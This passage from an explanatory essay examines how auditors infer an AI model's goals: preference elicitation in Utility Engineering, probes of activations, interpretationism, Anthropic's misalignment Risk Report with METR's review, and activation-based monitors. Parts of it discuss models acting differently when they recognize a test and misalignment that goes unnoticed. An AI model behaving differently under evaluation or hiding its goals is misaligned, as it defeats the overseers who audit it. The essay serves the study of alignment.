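Auditors can also have a model make choices and infer what it values from the pattern. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and required it to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

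They then gave each outcome $x$ a utility with a mean $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible. The chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on the gap between their means, measured against their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}, \qquad P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z).$$

Here $\Phi$ denotes the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the mean for $x$ is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

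These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Training a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly also changed its answers in new scenarios, which suggests that its answers have a common source. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

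The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from answers to questions, as when a model names a painting to save but doesn't have to save it. The model's utilities may guide what it says about outcomes but not what it does when it can bring them about. Psychologists faced a similar problem with the rats and solved it by watching what a rat did at the lever.

The answers also depend on the model's beliefs. The question presents each option as an observation and asks about the state of the world it implies, so two models with the same values may choose differently because they infer different things from the same observation.

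The most striking result concerns the value of lives. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To calculate such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of $N$ lives in country $X$ with the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

If $a$ is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is $e^{\Delta b / a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. A difference of 0.23 gives a rate of 10 if $a$ is 0.1, but only 1.6 if $a$ is 0.5. A high rate may therefore mean that the model is almost indifferent to the number of lives, rather than that it strongly prefers one nationality to the other.

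Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring people from one country over those from another if someone asks it outright. Both the denial and the choices that suggest such a preference are things the model is disposed to say, and it isn't obvious that either reveals a goal.

Linear probes could also predict an outcome's utility from the models' activations for its description. In the largest models, these predictions explained the models' choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. This shows that the activations contain information about utility, but not that the models use it to choose. The same limitation applies to the map of the grid decoded from GPT-OSS-20B.

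The probe's label may also be ambiguous. A model could encode a belief about how good *people* would think an outcome is, and a probe for the model's own preferences would pick up this belief wherever the two agree. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, and suspect that this is because their training data overlaps. Cases in which a model's choices depart from human opinion would help distinguish its preferences from its beliefs about what people prefer.

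### What an interpreter would count

*Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behavior. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that, on this view, a system desires the goals its actions promote and believes what would have to be true for its actions to promote them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Donald Davidson's claim that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs "is all there is to learn".

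On this view, the evidence for what a chatbot wants is how it would behave across the full range of situations it could meet. That behavior includes its answers to forced choices, its denials, its recipes and its code. An interpreter looks for the set of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of all of it. The single motive in Anthropic's game is a good candidate because it explains dozens of habits that otherwise have nothing in common. GPT-4o's choices about lives would be weaker evidence of what it wants if nothing else it did fitted them.

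For an interpretationist, activations are only indirect evidence of a model's goals. They can suggest what the model would do in untested situations, but they cannot override the complete pattern of its behavior. On this view, if a desire for correct code and a desire for approved code would produce the same behavior in every possible situation, there is no fact about which one the model has.

Davidson thought that an interpreter must work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time. Researchers studying the coin agent had to work out its goal and its beliefs. With a language model, they must also work out what its words mean. Human usage makes this easier, because they can start with the ordinary meanings of the model's words and revise them if the resulting interpretation makes no sense of what the model does.

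In practice, no auditor sees a model's whole pattern of behavior. If the model can recognize a test, its behavior in that test is weaker evidence of its goals, because it may behave differently elsewhere.

### Goals in current safety assessments

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report bases this claim on four lines of evidence: experience with Anthropic's earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the processes that produced the models it covers, and an alignment assessment of those models.

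Only the fourth examines the models directly. The other three rely on how these models were trained or on results from other models. Training history predicts a lot, as Brown and Young found with their maze agents. But agents that differed only in random seed sometimes made opposite choices in the same test, so good results from similarly trained models cannot replace examining the model itself.

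METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did not redact anything.

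A limit on what a model can do doesn't constrain the role or the reference of its goals. A mouse that can't get out of its cage will leave the cheese in the kitchen alone, whether or not it wants the cheese. The reassurance from such a limit also weakens with each more capable model, while good evidence about a model's goals would still be useful if that model gained new tools or more freedom to act.

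Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to get such evidence by fully explaining how networks work, breaking them into components and describing how these interact, much as other researchers did for the Sokoban agent. In December, Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) announced that the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating why models misbehaved. One reason for the change is that reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

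According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Monitors based on such tools already run in Anthropic's products, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

This weakens the deflationary view, whose best answer to the problem of untested situations required a complete description of the circuits. For now, developers have to rely on hypotheses about what a model is pursuing, such as correct code or the engineer's approval. Translated activations can suggest these hypotheses, which developers can then test using code with faults that the engineer would miss.
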